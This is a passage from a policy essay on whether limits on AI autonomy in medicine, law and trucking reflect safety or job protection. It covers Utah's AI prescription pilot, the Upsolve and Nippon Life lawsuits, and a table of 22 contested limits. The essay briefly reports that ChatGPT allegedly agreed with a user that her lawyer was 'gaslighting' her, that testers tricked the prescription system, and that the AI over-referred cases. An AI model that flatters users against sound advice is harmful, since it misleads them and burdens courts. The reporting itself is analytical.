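John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever anyone makes clinical decisions "without appropriate physician oversight". In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which is part of the state government, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension and said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgment, since a patient may otherwise stay for years on a drug that no longer suits them. The eight doctors and three physician assistants who signed the letter accused the state of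 letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. Both points were correct, but the first did not address the board's worry about the later stages. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had in effect been told they had no say, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

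Doctors have less financial interest in prescription renewals than it may appear. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that answering a patient's emailed request is unpaid work on top of a heavy administrative load. Doctors do earn money when a renewal requires a visit, and they have a longer-term reason to worry because Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, hopes to hand over many routine tasks to AI so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. Doctors' associations also oppose letting nurse practitioners and pharmacists take over more of their work, so their objection is not limited to machines.

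According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the board's best argument against the program also applies to its own profession. The fair comparison is with current practice, including the renewals patients miss because they cannot get an appointment.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, asked the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no medical jobs to protect, objected that human review becomes occasional rather than continuous. Its objection is evidence that the safety concern would exist even without doctors' interest in protecting their jobs.

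### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97 percent of the time. The AI sent the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who considered 31 percent of these referrals too cautious. Overall, the first doctor and the AI agreed in about 85 percent of cases, and when they disagreed, the AI was more often too cautious than not cautious enough.

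The doctors worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in the program passing, and the sample was small. Utah has since arranged an independent evaluation. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is the right comparison, although agreement between doctors doesn't prove that they are correct.

About three months into the agreement, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system did find vulnerabilities, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Even 250 patients without a serious incident would rule out only incident rates above about 1.2 percent. Because doctors approved each renewal first, the record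 reflects the safety of the software and the doctors together, as with a driverless truck that still has a safety driver.

A second pilot, by a company called Legion, has stricter rules for moving to the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce says it needs more than 98 percent agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists agreement rates among its measures but sets no pass marks. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first stage. A program that doctors agreed with 97 percent of the time, Doctronic's figure after a second opinion, would pass that stage only about one time in eight. If doctors disagree with each other more often than the threshold allows, a company is more likely to pass if its reviewers approve everything, and a company that employs its own reviewers has an obvious reason to prefer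 reviewers who do.

In response to the objections, the state removed one drug from the pilot's list, strengthened the requirements on health records, and set up a working group with the medical board. It still approved three more pilots in October 2026, one of which covers first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that these could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. By then the state had also brought in outside evaluators. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

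### An eye test without a doctor's reading

In April 2018 the FDA allowed a program called IDx-DR to decide by itself whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices, and many patients skip the yearly examination. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the eyes. Without a doctor reading the images, the program then reports either that the patient needs a specialist or that they should return in a year.

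Michael Abràmoff, an eye specialist who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the program on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where staff had only a few hours' training with the camera. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, so the researchers could compare the program's results with the best available evidence of disease rather than a doctor's opinion. The program caught 87.2 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others. Both figures beat the preset targets of 85 and 82.5 percent, although the margin of error for the first reached down to 81.8 percent. The program missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral, which matters more if they assume their eyes are healthy than if they return the next year.

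The benefit comes partly from more patients being examined. In a later trial with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI examination at their regular clinic had it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist completed an examination within six months.

The company accepts liability for the program's mistakes when clinics use it as directed, and it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association's policy is that the developer of an autonomous system should bear this risk. This gives the company a reason to keep measuring errors and spares the clinic's doctor from answering for a decision they did not make.

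Some eye specialists resisted at first, and colleagues nicknamed Abràmoff "the Retinator". But his program only reads screening images, and the patients it flags go on to see a specialist. Sedasys, by contrast, would have taken a paid service away from anaesthesiologists and given them little in return.

### Applying the four tests

Anaesthesiologists and Utah's medical board publicly cited safety, while Illinois officials cited both safety and jobs. The Illinois law does poorly on the hazard test because it exempts religious counselling and peer support, in which unlicensed people may talk to someone in crisis, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. It probably doesn't cover general chatbots that never advertise therapy either, although many people confide in them. The exemptions have other justifications, including religious freedom, but they leave the law most restrictive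 where licensed therapists compete for clients.

The same test gives a mixed result for Sedasys. Nurses already gave other sedatives without an anaesthesiologist present, but propofol is easier to overdose and cannot be reversed. Nobody offered any of these professions a guarantee of income, so the bargain test cannot be applied.

The data test separates the cases best.

| Case | What could lift the limit | What happened |
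|---|---|---|
| Sedasys | Trial results that satisfied the FDA | Approval after a long dispute, with an anaesthesia professional still on site |
| Illinois therapy law | A new statute | No test result can lift the ban |
| Doctronic | State officials' judgment of the review data | Still in the first stage after seven months |
| Legion | Agreement with doctors above 98 and then 99 percent | Review shrinks if it passes |
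| IDx-DR | Accuracy targets set before the trial | Permission to decide alone |

Job protection was probably not decisive for the limits on Sedasys, since the FDA had its own scientific reason to hesitate and a cautious agency would have wanted help nearby anyway. It contributed to the Illinois law, but the reported harms would probably have led to some restriction without it. Illinois might have chosen rules on disclosure and testing instead of a ban if the therapists' associations had not been involved, though this rests on a single comparison with Utah's milder law. In Utah, doctors' objections led to tighter limits on a pilot that officials had already decided to run, and job protection was not decisive.

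The eye test's design most cleanly let evidence change the limit. The company had to meet targets set beforehand, as judged by an independent reading centre, and then accepted liability for the result. Utah's stages come close, but they measure agreement with doctors rather than how patients fare. State officials are considering longer-term models, including supervised practice under a doctor and a "digital residency" before something like a physician's licence. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) suggests a credential whose holder would be strictly liable for the AI's work they sign. That would give the prescriber named on a Doctronic renewal a strong reason to read it, whereas under its current agreement Utah promises not to discipline one who doesn't.

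## Lawyers' licences and AI legal advice

Each American state defines the unauthorised practice of law for itself, through statutes and court rulings. New York's highest court has ruled that practising law includes giving "legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients". The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, applied that definition in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). New York's attorney general can sue offenders, and judges can punish them for contempt. In California, the state bar, which licenses lawyers, also investigates unlicensed people and companies.

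Most chatbot answers to legal questions raise no problem under lawyer-licensing rules. Anyone in New York may publish a guide to debt law, and people may represent themselves in court. But one New York court held that a paralegal broke the rules by using independent judgment to help a client fill in a form without a lawyer's supervision. A chatbot that reads a user's letter from a creditor and recommends a defence does much the same thing.

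The rules on who may practise law began as protection for litigants, at least in Illinois. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, many early states let almost anyone act as a lawyer, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the right to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, saying the law protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917, after companies had started to compete with lawyers for clerical and business work, the state also banned corporations from practising law.

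### Advice on a one-page form

Debt collectors file about a quarter of all lawsuits in New York's state courts. In 70 to 90 percent of these cases the defendant never responds and loses automatically, even if the debt is not real. The state produced a one-page form to make answering easier, but its boxes describe defences in legal terms, such as the creditor's failure to "mitigate damages".

Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers to give people free advice on whether to answer a lawsuit and which boxes to tick. The volunteers would follow a guide that outside experts had reviewed, and promise to obey lawyers' rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They would not draft documents or appear in court. One prospective volunteer, John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, collected 114 signatures from people who wanted his advice.

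Both sides agreed that the plan would break New York law. Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued the attorney general, Letitia James, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech, and in 2022 Judge Paul Crotty temporarily barred James from enforcing it against them. Crotty held that the law restricted speech based on its content, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He thought New York could have required some targeted training instead of full admission to the bar.

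In September 2025 the Second Circuit cancelled the injunction. It agreed that the volunteers' advice was speech. New York had argued that the law regulated legal reasoning, which precedes speech, but the court replied that the state would hardly prosecute people who worked out legal advice and never shared it. However, the court considered the law content-neutral because it treats people who advise creditors and people who advise debtors alike. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

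Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Kaplan reasoned that licensing reduces the risk of incompetent advice, hidden conflicts of interest and advisers who tell clients to mislead a court. He found Upsolve's assurance that its volunteers would be accurate "beside the point" because the test concerns unlicensed advisers in general. Upsolve remained free to post its whole training guide online. Its volunteers could also qualify for an exemption if they completed two semesters of law school and worked in an approved programme run by lawyers.

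Kaplan decided all this without hearing evidence. Yet Upsolve's programme had operated under the injunction, according to Wimer (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents Upsolve. Its clients' outcomes would be better evidence of harm or benefit than either side's predictions. The US Supreme Court refused on 30 March to review the 2025 ruling (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026), but Upsolve has appealed against Kaplan's decision. Shapiro and Burrus, who support Upsolve, describe the question now before the Second Circuit as whether the state must show with evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone (*Amicus Brief*).

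### Could free speech protect a chatbot's advice?

The 2025 ruling treats individual legal advice as speech, which gives an AI company part of an argument. But under Kaplan's approach, excellent test results would not help the company in court, because the state does not have to consider how good a particular adviser is. The Second Circuit also left open whether drafting court documents counts as speech, and chatbots draft many of them.

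One of Kaplan's reasons is that the law is a restriction rather than a ban, because anyone who meets the requirements can get a licence. This reason applies poorly to software, which can't go to law school or show good moral character. An AI company could therefore argue that New York bans its product outright, although the state could reply that the company is free to employ lawyers to supervise the product.

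Courts elsewhere may be more sympathetic. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, treated a veterinarian's remote advice as speech, and the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, found in 2025 that one licensing law failed even intermediate scrutiny.

The day after declining to hear Upsolve's case, the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, about a Colorado law that bars licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" with minors. It reversed a ruling in Colorado's favour, with only Justice Jackson dissenting, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). The decision probably helps Upsolve less than it might seem to, because Colorado had banned a particular kind of counselling, whereas New York's rule applies whatever the advice is.

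### An insurer sues OpenAI

A lawsuit in Illinois tests how the licensing rules apply to a chatbot. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024. A year later, Dela Torre's lawyer explained that the settlement ruled out reopening the case. According to Nippon, Dela Torre then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had been "gaslighting" a client, and the chatbot agreed. Dela Torre fired the lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist.

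Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts, and practising law without a licence. Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who gave the same help would clearly have broken the law. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", and also argues that ChatGPT only predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon alleges. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for the tools it makes.

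OpenAI's argument about intent addresses the first two claims. It matters less to the third if practising law means giving legal advice to a particular person. It could also weaken a free-speech defence, because a company that says nobody meant anything by the advice will find it harder to claim the advice as its own speech. Nippon sued under the older Illinois statute, written for individuals, although the 1917 ban on corporations practising law seems to fit the case better. A dismissal might therefore settle little about AI companies in general.

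Licensing rules exist mainly to protect clients, but in this case the client's opponent is invoking them. Nippon's complaint is about the cost of dealing with the filings. That harm is real and may be growing. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers. Courts can also deal with it directly, by penalising litigants who file false citations or repeat hopeless claims, whoever wrote them.

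### DoNotPay and the missing tests

DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against it for deceiving customers, without needing to decide whether it was practising law. In its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the agency alleged that the company had not tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer, had hired no lawyers to check the results, and had not had its staff test the quality of most of the legal features.

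The product was crude. Subscribers, who at one time paid $36 every two months, could ask the chatbot to sue someone for assault. It took a short phrase describing the incident and produced a half-page letter demanding money. If they typed in more, it gave an irrelevant stock reply. The company's website displayed praise attributed to the Los Angeles Times, but a high-school student had written it for the paper's site for young people. The product is poor evidence of what current AI models can do with a legal problem.

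Under the final order of January 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may not claim to perform like a lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, which the FTC defines as objective tests by qualified people using methods the profession accepts. The order also covers claims about other professional services, including medical ones.

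This approach lets a company make the claim once it has the evidence, which New York's law never allows. But it only controls what companies advertise, so a chatbot that makes no promises and gives terrible advice would not break an order like this one.

The California bar had started earlier but achieved less. It opened an investigation into unauthorised practice in November 2021, and two months later DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop using the "robot lawyer" slogan. The bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023, but according to the FTC, the company was still using the slogan that November.

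### Utah's trial of new legal services

Utah's Supreme Court, which regulates lawyers in the state, has exempted some companies from the usual rules since August 2020. Under this "sandbox", non-lawyers may own legal businesses or provide legal services while the court's innovation office watches for harm. The state's prescription pilot is similar but newer.

The office defined three kinds of harm: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a client's failure to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of a service the client did not need. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) counted 14 complaints by January 2024, nine of them about one of these harms. Companies in the trial had provided 76,216 services by then, which works out to about one complaint for every 5,400 services and one harm-related complaint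 for every 8,500. The evaluation gives the complaint rate as under 0.01 percent, but it was nearly 0.02 percent.

That rate is low, but it is weaker evidence of quality than it appears, because clients, like patients, often cannot tell when advice is bad. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the most common service for much of the trial's first two years, and a mistake in a will may not be discovered until the client has died. If only one harmed client in fifty complained, the nine complaints would represent 450 people, or about 0.6 percent of services. Nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers, so even an accurate rate could not be compared with theirs. Three audits, however, found no substantial harm.

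The trial also contains little evidence about AI working alone. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer involved provided 79 percent of the services. Non-lawyers and other software provided about 14,000 services, also with a lawyer involved. If all nine harm-related complaints came from that group, its rate would be one complaint per 1,550 services. The court approved only one company in its "high innovation" category, and that company withdrew without serving a client.

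Law360 reported that some lawyers opposed the trial from the start, citing ethics and the influence of business interests. The trial's chairman, John Lund, answered that companies could still afford lawyers while "vast portions of folks go to court on their own". By early 2023 the court had approved 49 companies. It then stopped taking applications and narrowed the trial to services for people who lack legal help.

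In the column *The Sandbox 2.0*, Utah State Bar president Christiansen (2023) credited the changes to a dialogue between lawyers and the court, and predicted that both consumers and Bar members would benefit. Cornett and colleagues agree that resistance within the profession helped shape the rules, but also describe an office short of staff and money. The Utah State Bar's 2026 *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation Customer Feedback Form* lists seven organisations.

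IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* estimates that the trial produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for each dollar spent in its first three years. IAALS, the research institute that employs Cornett and Bednarz, also designed the model that Utah adopted, so it has a stake in the result.

### Lawyers' duties, unmet need and lawyers' fees

Besides testing knowledge, licensing requires lawyers to keep clients' secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and be honest with the court, and they can lose their licence for failing to. If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre's case shows the value of these duties, because the lawyer gave an unwelcome but apparently correct answer while the chatbot gave the one the user seemed to want. Angry or frightened people are especially likely to act on that kind of agreement, and the resulting lawsuit also costs other people money.

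The reply is that most of the people Upsolve wanted to help would never have had a lawyer. Without a trained volunteer they would lose by default, so even a volunteer who made some mistakes could leave them much better off. The research on midwives supports this. The Institute for Justice adds that New Yorkers already get legal advice from barbers, bartenders and chatbots. If so, the state's rule has stopped only the advisers who were willing to follow professional standards.

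Critics also argue that these rules protect lawyers' income. In *Upsolve v. James*, a brief from the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry and Greenberg (2026) argue that lawyers historically championed the rules to limit competition. AI makes this protection more valuable to lawyers. As Lovén points out, if AI cuts the cost of producing legal work while the number of licensed people still determines its price, the licence holders keep the difference. But the argument explains the general rule much better than its use against Upsolve, whose clients could not pay for a lawyer.

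### Applying the four tests

New York publicly defended its law as consumer protection, and Upsolve's own complaint accepted that this was the law's purpose. Utah's Bar president cited lawyers' interests as well as consumers'.

The cases differ in the role they give to evidence. DoNotPay can advertise itself as equal to a lawyer once it has tests that prove it. Kaplan wrote that no outside evidence could show that New York's licence requirements were unreasonably burdensome. Utah collected data, but narrowed its trial while complaints were rare.

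The hazard test gives New York some support. Its law allows advice in a pamphlet that it bans in conversation, which makes sense if people rely more on advice about their own case. The law also covers free advice, where no lawyer's fee is at stake. The result in Utah is less favourable to lawyers. Business services had become the most common kind in the trial before the new focus on unmet need. Public need is a good reason for that focus, but it also suits lawyers because it steers the trial towards clients who could not have afforded one.

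No one offered to guarantee lawyers' income. The closest thing to a bargain was again in Utah, where the Bar's leaders praised the trial after the court narrowed it, although the complaint record had not changed.

Job protection was not decisive in the DoNotPay case, which was about advertising, or in Nippon's suit, where the plaintiff is an insurer. It probably contributed to the breadth of New York's rules. Some licensing would exist without it because courts want competent people to appear before them, but that alone makes it harder to explain a ban on free help with a tick-box form. Job protection also contributed to the narrowing in Utah and may have been decisive there, though the staff shortage could have forced a smaller trial anyway.

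An agenda from the Utah Supreme Court (2025) shows a new committee reviewing the state's regulatory reforms. The trial of these reforms ends in 2027, when the court must decide what to make permanent. Unless the court approves a service that works without a lawyer before then, its seven years of data will include almost nothing on whether software can safely give legal advice by itself.

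## How often job protection decided the outcome

The disputes over pumps, vehicles, cranes, bank machines and licences involved 22 limits, including some that failed and some that lasted only because nobody lifted them. In the table below, the reasons on record are the result of the record test. For the other three tests, "safety" means the result favours a safety reason, "interest" means it favours somebody's jobs, pay or profits, and a dash means the test produced no result. The table leaves out Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and the IDx-DR eye test because neither case ended with a limit that kept a person in charge of the machine, and the DoNotPay order because it governs advertising.

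| Limit | Who sought it | Reasons on record | Safety evidence then | Data test | Hazard test | Bargain test | Job motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey self-service petrol ban, 1949 | Petrol dealers | Safety | No serious fires in Los Angeles County | Interest | Interest | – | Contributing at most |
| Oregon self-service petrol ban, to 2023 | Legislators, later a grocery union | Safety and jobs | No fire data in the repeal debate | Interest | Interest | Interest, loosely | Contributing |
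| California ban on heavy autonomous trucks, 2018–2026 | State DMV | Safety | None from Californian roads | Mixed | Safety | – | Not decisive |
| California bills for a driver in the cab, 2023 and 2024 (vetoed) | Teamsters | Safety and jobs | Very little on heavy trucks | Mixed | Interest | Safety, weakly | Decisive |
| California truck permits, 2026 | State DMV | Safety and growth | Company tests in other states | Safety | Safety | – | Not decisive |
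| New York City's lapsed Waymo permit, 2026 | City government | Safety and jobs | Eight cars, no reported collisions | Interest | – | – | Decisive |
| New York State's withdrawn robotaxi plan, 2026 | Labour, taxi lobby, some legislators | None given by the governor | Waymo's record elsewhere | – | Mixed | – | Contributing |
| Massachusetts' dropped robotaxi provision, 2026 | Unions | Mainly jobs | Waymo's own crash comparison | Interest | Interest | – | Decisive |
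| California law on robotaxi support staff, 2026 | SEIU | Safety, with jobs in the findings | 1,593 long stops in a blackout | Mixed | Mixed | – | Contributing |
| Third cockpit seat on the Boeing 737, 1970s | Pilots' union | Safety | FAA approval of two-person crews | Mixed | Interest | Interest | Decisive |
| Two pilots at the controls in Europe, 2025 | EASA | Safety | No proof that one pilot is as safe | Safety | – | – | Not decisive |
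| Two-person train crews, 2024 | Rail unions | Safety | No accident rates by crew size | Mixed | Mixed | – | Decisive |
| Conditions on automated track inspection, 2025 | FRA | Safety | Counts of defects found by machine | Safety | – | – | Not decisive |
| East and Gulf Coast crane rules, 2025 | ILA | Jobs | Interviews, little injury data | Interest | Interest | Interest | Decisive |
| Indian limits on bank machines, 1983–1993 | Bank unions | Jobs | Handwritten books badly late | Interest | Interest | Interest | Decisive |
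| New York Stock Exchange limits on automatic trading, to 2005 | Exchange members | Steadier prices | Little until 2020 | – | – | Mixed | Contributing |
| Trading halts and order checks, 1988–2018 | Market regulators | Market safety | Losses in particular crashes | Safety | Safety | – | Not decisive |
| Anaesthesia professional on site for Sedasys, 2013 | FDA, anaesthesiologists | Safety | A trial with no specialist comparison | Safety | Mixed | – | Not decisive |
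| Illinois ban on AI therapy, 2025 | Therapists' associations | Safety and jobs | Reported harms, one favourable trial | Interest | Interest | – | Contributing |
| Utah's limits on AI prescription renewals, 2026 | State officials, medical board | Safety | Early rates of agreement with doctors | Mixed | – | – | Not decisive |
| New York's ban on unlicensed legal advice, upheld in 2026 | State government | Consumer protection | The court heard none | Interest | Safety, partly | – | Contributing |
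| Utah's narrowed trial of legal services, 2023 | The state bar and court | Consumers' and lawyers' interests | Few complaints | Interest | Interest | Interest, loosely | Contributing |

Job protection was decisive or probably decisive in seven of the 22 cases, contributed in eight and was not decisive in seven. Among the first seven, it was definitely decisive only for the crane rules and the Indian bank limits.

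Several of these judgments were close. Oregon's ban might have survived if the grocery union had fought the repeal. The FRA had its own safety reason for a train crew rule, but it had earlier dropped the idea on much the same evidence. Legislators' distrust of the DMV may have mattered as much to California's truck bills as the Teamsters did. Union objections may have prolonged the DMV's older truck ban without causing it. Illinois would probably have restricted AI therapy anyway, though perhaps more mildly. A staff shortage alone might have shrunk Utah's legal trial.

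Of the seven decisive cases, three are contracts or agreements with employers, two are permissions that officials let drop, and one is a pair of bills that never became law. The seventh, the train crew rule, is the only new public regulation in force. Unions could decide an outcome when an employer needed their consent or a politician could give way quietly, but seldom when a public body had to write a new rule.

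The table includes only cases that somebody fought over in public, so seven in 22 is not an estimate of how often job protection decides autonomy limits in general. Uncontested rules, such as trading halts, probably rest on safety more often, and a random sample would contain many more of them. The table could also understate the role of job protection, since unions and employers agree on many terms that never reach the news. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a Eurofound survey in which 20 percent of European services unions reported a collective agreement that addresses AI, and 42 percent were discussing or negotiating one. Some of the existing agreements may only promise consultation.

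The rows also overlap, because the Teamsters or a union within it took part in at least four of the cases. The test results and the verdicts come from one reading of the same record, so their agreement does not independently confirm either.

### Bills that require a driver

State legislatures allow a wider count because bills leave a record even when they fail. Jenkins (2026), *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes nine bills to keep a human driver in autonomous trucks, none of which became law. In 2025, bills failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas, and Governor Jared Polis of Colorado vetoed a fifth. In 2026, Polis vetoed another, and a bill that the Alaska House had passed unanimously stalled in the Senate. Two narrower bills also died, one in Alabama on oversized loads and one in Iowa on hazardous cargo.

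The failure of all nine human-operator bills doesn't show that they do worse than other AI bills, because most bills fail. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counts 1,116 AI-related state bills introduced from 2020 to 2025, of which 175, or 16 percent, became law. If each of the nine had that chance of passing, all of them would fail about 22 percent of the time (0.843⁹).

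Alabama's transport department asked for the Alabama bill because it wanted trained drivers to handle massive loads, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026). The department had no drivers' jobs to defend, but it had no more success than the Teamsters.

Colorado came closest to a general requirement. According to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*, its 2025 bill passed the House 55 to 9 and the Senate 27 to 8 before the veto. In 2026 the sponsors first tried to bypass the governor by putting the question to voters, but the version that passed was an ordinary bill. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) shows that it required a person with a commercial licence in the vehicle, who had to sit in the driver's seat only if the cargo was hazardous. Fines began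 at $1,000 and doubled with each offence. Polis vetoed this bill too, although it had wide bipartisan support, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

Miami Herald (2026) reports that Polis's office unsuccessfully proposed limiting the driver requirement to cases such as oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous materials. The rejection suggests that the motive was protecting jobs, because the proposal would have kept drivers where a crash would be worst and dropped the requirement for ordinary freight, which employs far more people. The Colorado General Assembly's committee record also lists the state's transport department and State Patrol among the witnesses against the bill. Both agencies deal with crashes, but they belong to the administration of a governor who had already vetoed a similar bill.

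Safety still explains some of the votes. Jenkins cites a March 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, in which 85 percent of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with autonomous trucks. A legislator with no obligation to a union could vote to require a driver in every truck to please those people.

### Bills that allow driverless vehicles

Labour groups have had more success when they opposed a bill. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* reported on 6 May 2026 that bills to expand driverless vehicle use had stalled that year in at least eight states, among them New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* credits the Teamsters with helping to defeat bills in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. The two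 reports name seven states between them, and the dropped provision in Massachusetts and the failed bill in Washington DC bring the total to nine places.

Unions therefore stopped, or helped to stop, at least eight permissions in a period when they won none of the nine requirements. This fits the expectation that blocking a change is easier than winning one, because the old rule stays if nothing passes. But it is weak evidence of union power, because most bills stall anyway. If permission bills pass about as often as other AI bills, only one or two of the eight would have become law without union opposition. The odds of passage were probably better in New York, where the governor had put the plan in the budget.

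A proper test would also need a count of the permission bills that passed, which nobody seems to have published. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025) found 67 bills on autonomous vehicles in 25 states in 2025, and new laws in Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia. Not all of those laws granted permission. One in Montana required the transport department to study whether trucks could safely travel in electronically linked convoys.

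States that considered both bills requiring a human operator and bills permitting driverless vehicles are more informative. In Maryland, a bill requiring an operator failed in 2025 and a bill permitting driverless vehicles stalled in 2026. Minnesota's bill to permit them failed in 2026, and in April its human-operator bills were stuck in committee, close to their deadlines. Neither side could change the law there or in Massachusetts, where the deadlock kept commercial driverless service illegal.

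In Texas the same deadlock helped the companies. State law already allowed driverless trucks, so Aurora could keep running its trucks between Dallas and Houston after the Teamsters' bill failed in 2025. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican who wants Congress to override state driver requirements, says 35 states now allow autonomous trucks to be tested or deployed. If he is right, doing nothing now favours the companies in most states. Inaction has also become more common. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), 29 states enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 39 in the first half of 2025.

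The failure of the requirements also depends on very few people. Legislatures in California and Colorado each passed two truck bills by large majorities, and Gavin Newsom and Jared Polis vetoed all four. Term limits bar both governors from another term, and Newsom's elected successor has promised the Teamsters to reverse the DMV's rules. One or two new governors could end the unions' run of defeats without any change in union strength or crash data. Congress could then override any state requirements the unions win. The House Transportation Committee has advanced a bill that includes parts of Fong's proposal.

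### What predicts such rules

The best statistical evidence concerns occupational licences, which are older and more numerous than rules about AI. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) records when each state began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. Jobs in which mistakes could do customers more harm were more likely to need a licence, and states tended to regulate them earlier, as one would expect if licensing were a response to safety concerns.

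Self-interest mattered too. In nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. The associations may not have caused the whole rise, because people may organise when a law already looks likely. Trades that faced more competition from immigrants were also more likely to become regulated. This evidence is stronger because Carollo and colleagues predicted how many immigrants would enter each trade in each state from where earlier migrants had settled and what work they did, which local licensing plans should not affect.

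A machine is also a new competitor, so the result suggests that pressure for autonomy limits will grow as systems improve, even if they also become safer. The limits may also last, because states seldom repealed licences. Workers have good reason to want licences, because *Licensure as a Credential* (Blair and Chung, 2024) found that they gave workers some protection from unemployment in both the Great Recession and the Covid-19 recession.

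There is less research on AI laws themselves. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. They estimated each state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year from its economy, politics and neighbours. States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt one, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of job losses led to AI laws. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid the subject when voters are worried about work.

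That finding provides little evidence about autonomy limits. The 27 laws include some that promote AI and some that restrict it, and fear for jobs should make only the restrictive laws more likely. Higher inflation was also associated with fewer laws, but the study used one national inflation figure per year, so it cannot separate the effect of inflation from that of other nationwide changes that year.

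*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) is more relevant. It compared pairs of states and drew on interviews, and found that states learned from one another about autonomous vehicles, with help from intergovernmental organisations and private companies. Rules that permit autonomous vehicles can therefore spread from one state to others through the industry's contacts, much as the Teamsters promote their bill in one state after another.

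Parinandi and colleagues did not include union strength as a variable, and the licensing study measures professional associations, not unions. None of the bills Jenkins followed became law, so a study of union membership and human-operator laws would have to look at which states introduce such bills and how legislators vote on them.

### Declared and concealed motives

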